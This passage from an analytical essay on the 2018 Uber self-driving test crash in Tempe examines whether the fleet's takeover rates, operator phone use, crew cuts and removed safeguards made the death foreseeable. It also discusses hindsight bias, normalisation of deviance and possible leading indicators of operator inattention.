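The takeover rate also indicated how reliable the operators had to be. In *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* (Robohub, 2018), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued that a car needing very frequent interventions needs highly reliable safety driving, which in most cases means two people. He thought one operator was acceptable for a mature project, but suspected that Uber had switched from two to one far too soon.

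The minor collisions are much weaker evidence. Other vehicles caused most of the 37 crashes and incidents by running into Uber's cars, usually from behind. If those impacts suggested any software fault, it was that the cars braked too readily. An engineer who tried to fix that might have made the car slower to brake, which would have increased the danger to Herzberg. The incident most like the fatal crash was the collision with the bent bicycle-lane post. The post was partly in the car's lane, as Herzberg was 1.5 seconds before the car hit her. The NTSB does not say how the ADS classified the post, so the two collisions may not share a cause.

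The phone breaches could have raised the share of hazards that operators missed. The operator in the crash looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. If operators had behaved like this during 1 per cent of the fleet's driving and missed every hazard that arose while they were looking down, they would have missed at least 0.34 per cent of critical situations, more than three times the one in 1,000 in the optimistic forecast. This calculation overstates the effect of short glances, because an operator might still react in time after one. But managers had caught 18 people and had seldom looked for more, so they could not rule out a problem of that size.

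The crash came about five months after ATG cut its crews to one operator, but that timing is weak evidence that the cut contributed. At 10,000 miles a day, the fleet drove about 1.5 million miles before the change was complete and 1.4 million after it. Even if crew size had made no difference, a single death would have had about an even chance of falling in the later period. The argument against solo driving depends instead on what a second person could do, and ATG may have partly accepted it. According to Robohub's summary of the New York Times report, Uber still used two people in its more difficult tests. If that is right, the company thought a second person was worth paying for when it expected trouble, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the co-pilot was only there to take notes.

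The timing of Miller's email, five days before the crash, was mostly chance. Even at 33 deaths per 100 million miles, which nobody could have calculated before Herzberg died, the fleet had only a 1.7 per cent chance of killing someone in any five days. Over a year the chance would have been about 70 per cent. A recipient could reasonably have concluded that the programme needed urgent changes, but had no reason to expect a death that week.

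Miller also wrote little about this kind of failure in the published passages of his email. He described a car on a sidewalk and asked for a second operator, but didn't mention jaywalkers, phones or the braking delay there. His proposal to cut the fleet by 85 per cent did not depend on anyone identifying the fault. If ATG had chosen the cars at random and parked them by Sunday evening, there would have been an 85 per cent chance that the car that hit Herzberg was among them.

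### The case against reading the record as a forecast

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know its outcome, which is called hindsight bias. Fortune's coverage may be an example. In March, Fortune (2017) mentioned difficult urban driving as a mitigating factor for Uber's takeover figures and said that its mileage compared slightly better with the competition. Six days after the 2018 crash, Morris wrote in the same magazine that troubling signs had long been rampant. Hindsight does not explain all of the change, because the earlier article was already critical of Uber's progress, and by 2018 reporters had learned about the smaller crews and the missed target. But the 2017 takeover figures, which had seemed open to a milder reading a year earlier, had not changed.

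Green lists hindsight among the biases that lead investigators to blame the person closest to an accident. Caution about hindsight should also apply to ATG's managers, whom Green criticises for ignoring warning signs. Green's stronger argument against them doesn't depend on the outcome. ATG had years and large resources to design its tests, and research on automation complacency was available throughout, whereas the operator had a few seconds.

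The difference between a death and a near miss was also very small. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, calls the crash "nearly a close call", because police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car. That takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace. Braking at about 1.6 m/s², less than a quarter of ATG's limit, would have delayed the car by that long if it had begun three seconds before impact. The software, the distracted operator and the warnings would have been the same, but nobody would have died. No analyst could have predicted whether Herzberg would have that extra half-second, which is a good reason to investigate near misses almost as thoroughly as deaths.

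Other companies had warnings too. Templeton wrote that even the best teams had major failures in the early days, and that he had been in cars that suddenly started to drive off the road. Sumwalt's concern about other developers also suggests that ATG was not unique. If weaknesses like ATG's were common and deaths rare, a forecaster who relied on those weaknesses would have predicted many deaths that never happened.

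The lack of deaths at other companies doesn't show that the warnings were harmless, because most fleets had driven too little for a death to be likely. Cruise logged 9,776 miles in 2016, according to Fortune. Even if its cars had been 100 times as dangerous as the average driver, the expected number of deaths over that distance would have been 0.01. A fleet as large as Uber's and ten times as dangerous as the average driver would probably have killed nobody.

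The objection does refute the claim that the record showed a death was certain or near. But a precaution against an unlikely harm can still be worth taking, especially if it is cheap and other people bear the risk. Macrae, citing the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, describes self-driving cars that learn by trial and error on public streets as experiments that place citizens at direct risk. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in one. If the warnings had been false alarms, ATG would have done some unnecessary video checks and paid a second operator in each car.

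### Why missing safeguards are informative

John Paul MacDuffie, a management scholar quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, focused on the safeguards Uber had removed rather than on how often its cars had crashed. He was troubled that Uber had switched from two drivers to one, turned off the cars' safety equipment during tests, and used lidar only on the roof when other manufacturers also put it on the sides.

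The loss of a safeguard can be a better warning than a collision count. Suppose that a test fleet is as safe as the average driver and that its emergency braking system prevents nine out of ten crashes that would otherwise be fatal. If the company switches the system off, the expected number of deaths over 3 million miles rises tenfold, from 0.033 to 0.33, yet there is still a 72 per cent chance of no deaths. The company's fatal-crash record will probably look the same as before, but anyone who knows about the change can see that the risk has gone up.

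How much risk increases when a safeguard is removed depends on which safeguards remain. The NTSB made this point about Volvo's emergency braking, and noted that ATG's own system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced. ATG's changes to the crew and the braking all increased its reliance on the same person's attention. Their effects on risk could therefore multiply, and a manager who approved each change separately could easily have underestimated the combined risk.

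A regulator who saw all three changes in 2017 would have had good reason to question ATG, but could not have known which of them would matter. MacDuffie's concern about the lidar, for example, turned out to have little to do with the crash. The roof-mounted sensor detected Herzberg early enough, but the software misclassified her.

### Normalisation of deviance

In her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation of how competent people stop recognising warnings. After earlier flights, engineers had found unexpected damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because the shuttle had returned safely each time, they revised how much damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules,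 and each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one.

Macrae drew on Vaughan's work and other theories of accidents to analyse 48 reports and documents about the Uber crash. Parts of ATG's record fit Vaughan's idea well. Miller was reportedly told that near collisions happened all the time, and ATG kept half of the operators caught breaking the phone policy. In both cases, people seem to have become used to something that should have alarmed them, although the first rests on Miller's word and some of the phone cases may have been minor.

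The operator's behaviour fits the same pattern. Her longest look away from the road, on the first lap that night, had no consequences. Each uneventful lap made the next long glance seem safer, much as each successful flight had made the damaged seals seem safer.

But NASA's engineers had to argue, in formal reviews before each launch, that the damage was acceptable. ATG had no comparable procedure, and for much of what went wrong it had no agreed standard to deviate from. No rule required anyone to stop the cars at a given rate of near misses, so nobody had to decide whether the rate was tolerable. This failure is simpler than the one Vaughan described, and a company can correct it by setting limits before testing starts, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse the results.

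### Leading indicators that ATG could have used

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the accident rate does. Researchers can't test one properly with a single death, because they need to compare it with later accidents over many miles or many fleets. Macrae sorts the sources of risk in the Uber case into five groups (structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural), which make a useful list of places to look. But the framework comes from a single accident whose outcome was already known, so it can't show how often the same conditions exist without anyone dying.

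The cameras facing ATG's operators offered a more specific indicator. Green cites Large and colleagues (2017), who found that people supervising an automated car spend more time on other tasks as their trust in it grows. If ATG had tracked month by month how long each operator looked away from the road, it could have seen complacency developing without waiting for a collision.

Templeton suggested testing operators more directly. The car would occasionally simulate a failure, for example by drifting out of its lane when it was safe, and would correct itself if the operator didn't respond. The company would score operators on their reactions. At three tests an hour, this would also give them something to do during long quiet stretches.

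Such a programme would have produced results quickly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than one failure in 100, a company needs about 300 tests without a miss. With all 40 Tempe cars on the road, ATG could have run that many in two and a half hours. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would have taken about 3,000 tests, or 25 hours. The tests could have identified inattentive operators almost as quickly. An operator who looked down for a third of the time, and missed each failure that began during a glance, would have had a 98 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten tests. Ten tests would have taken less than three and a half hours of driving.

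Real results would be less clear-cut. An operator may feel the car drift without looking at the road, and people who expect a test every 20 minutes are more alert than people who expect nothing. Catching a lane drift is also a poor measure of whether an operator would notice a pedestrian in the dark. Deliberate errors on public roads carry some danger, so ATG might have had to run the harder tests on its closed course. Even so, the company could have had a usable estimate of its operators' attention within a week, whereas its fleet would have needed decades to measure its death rate.
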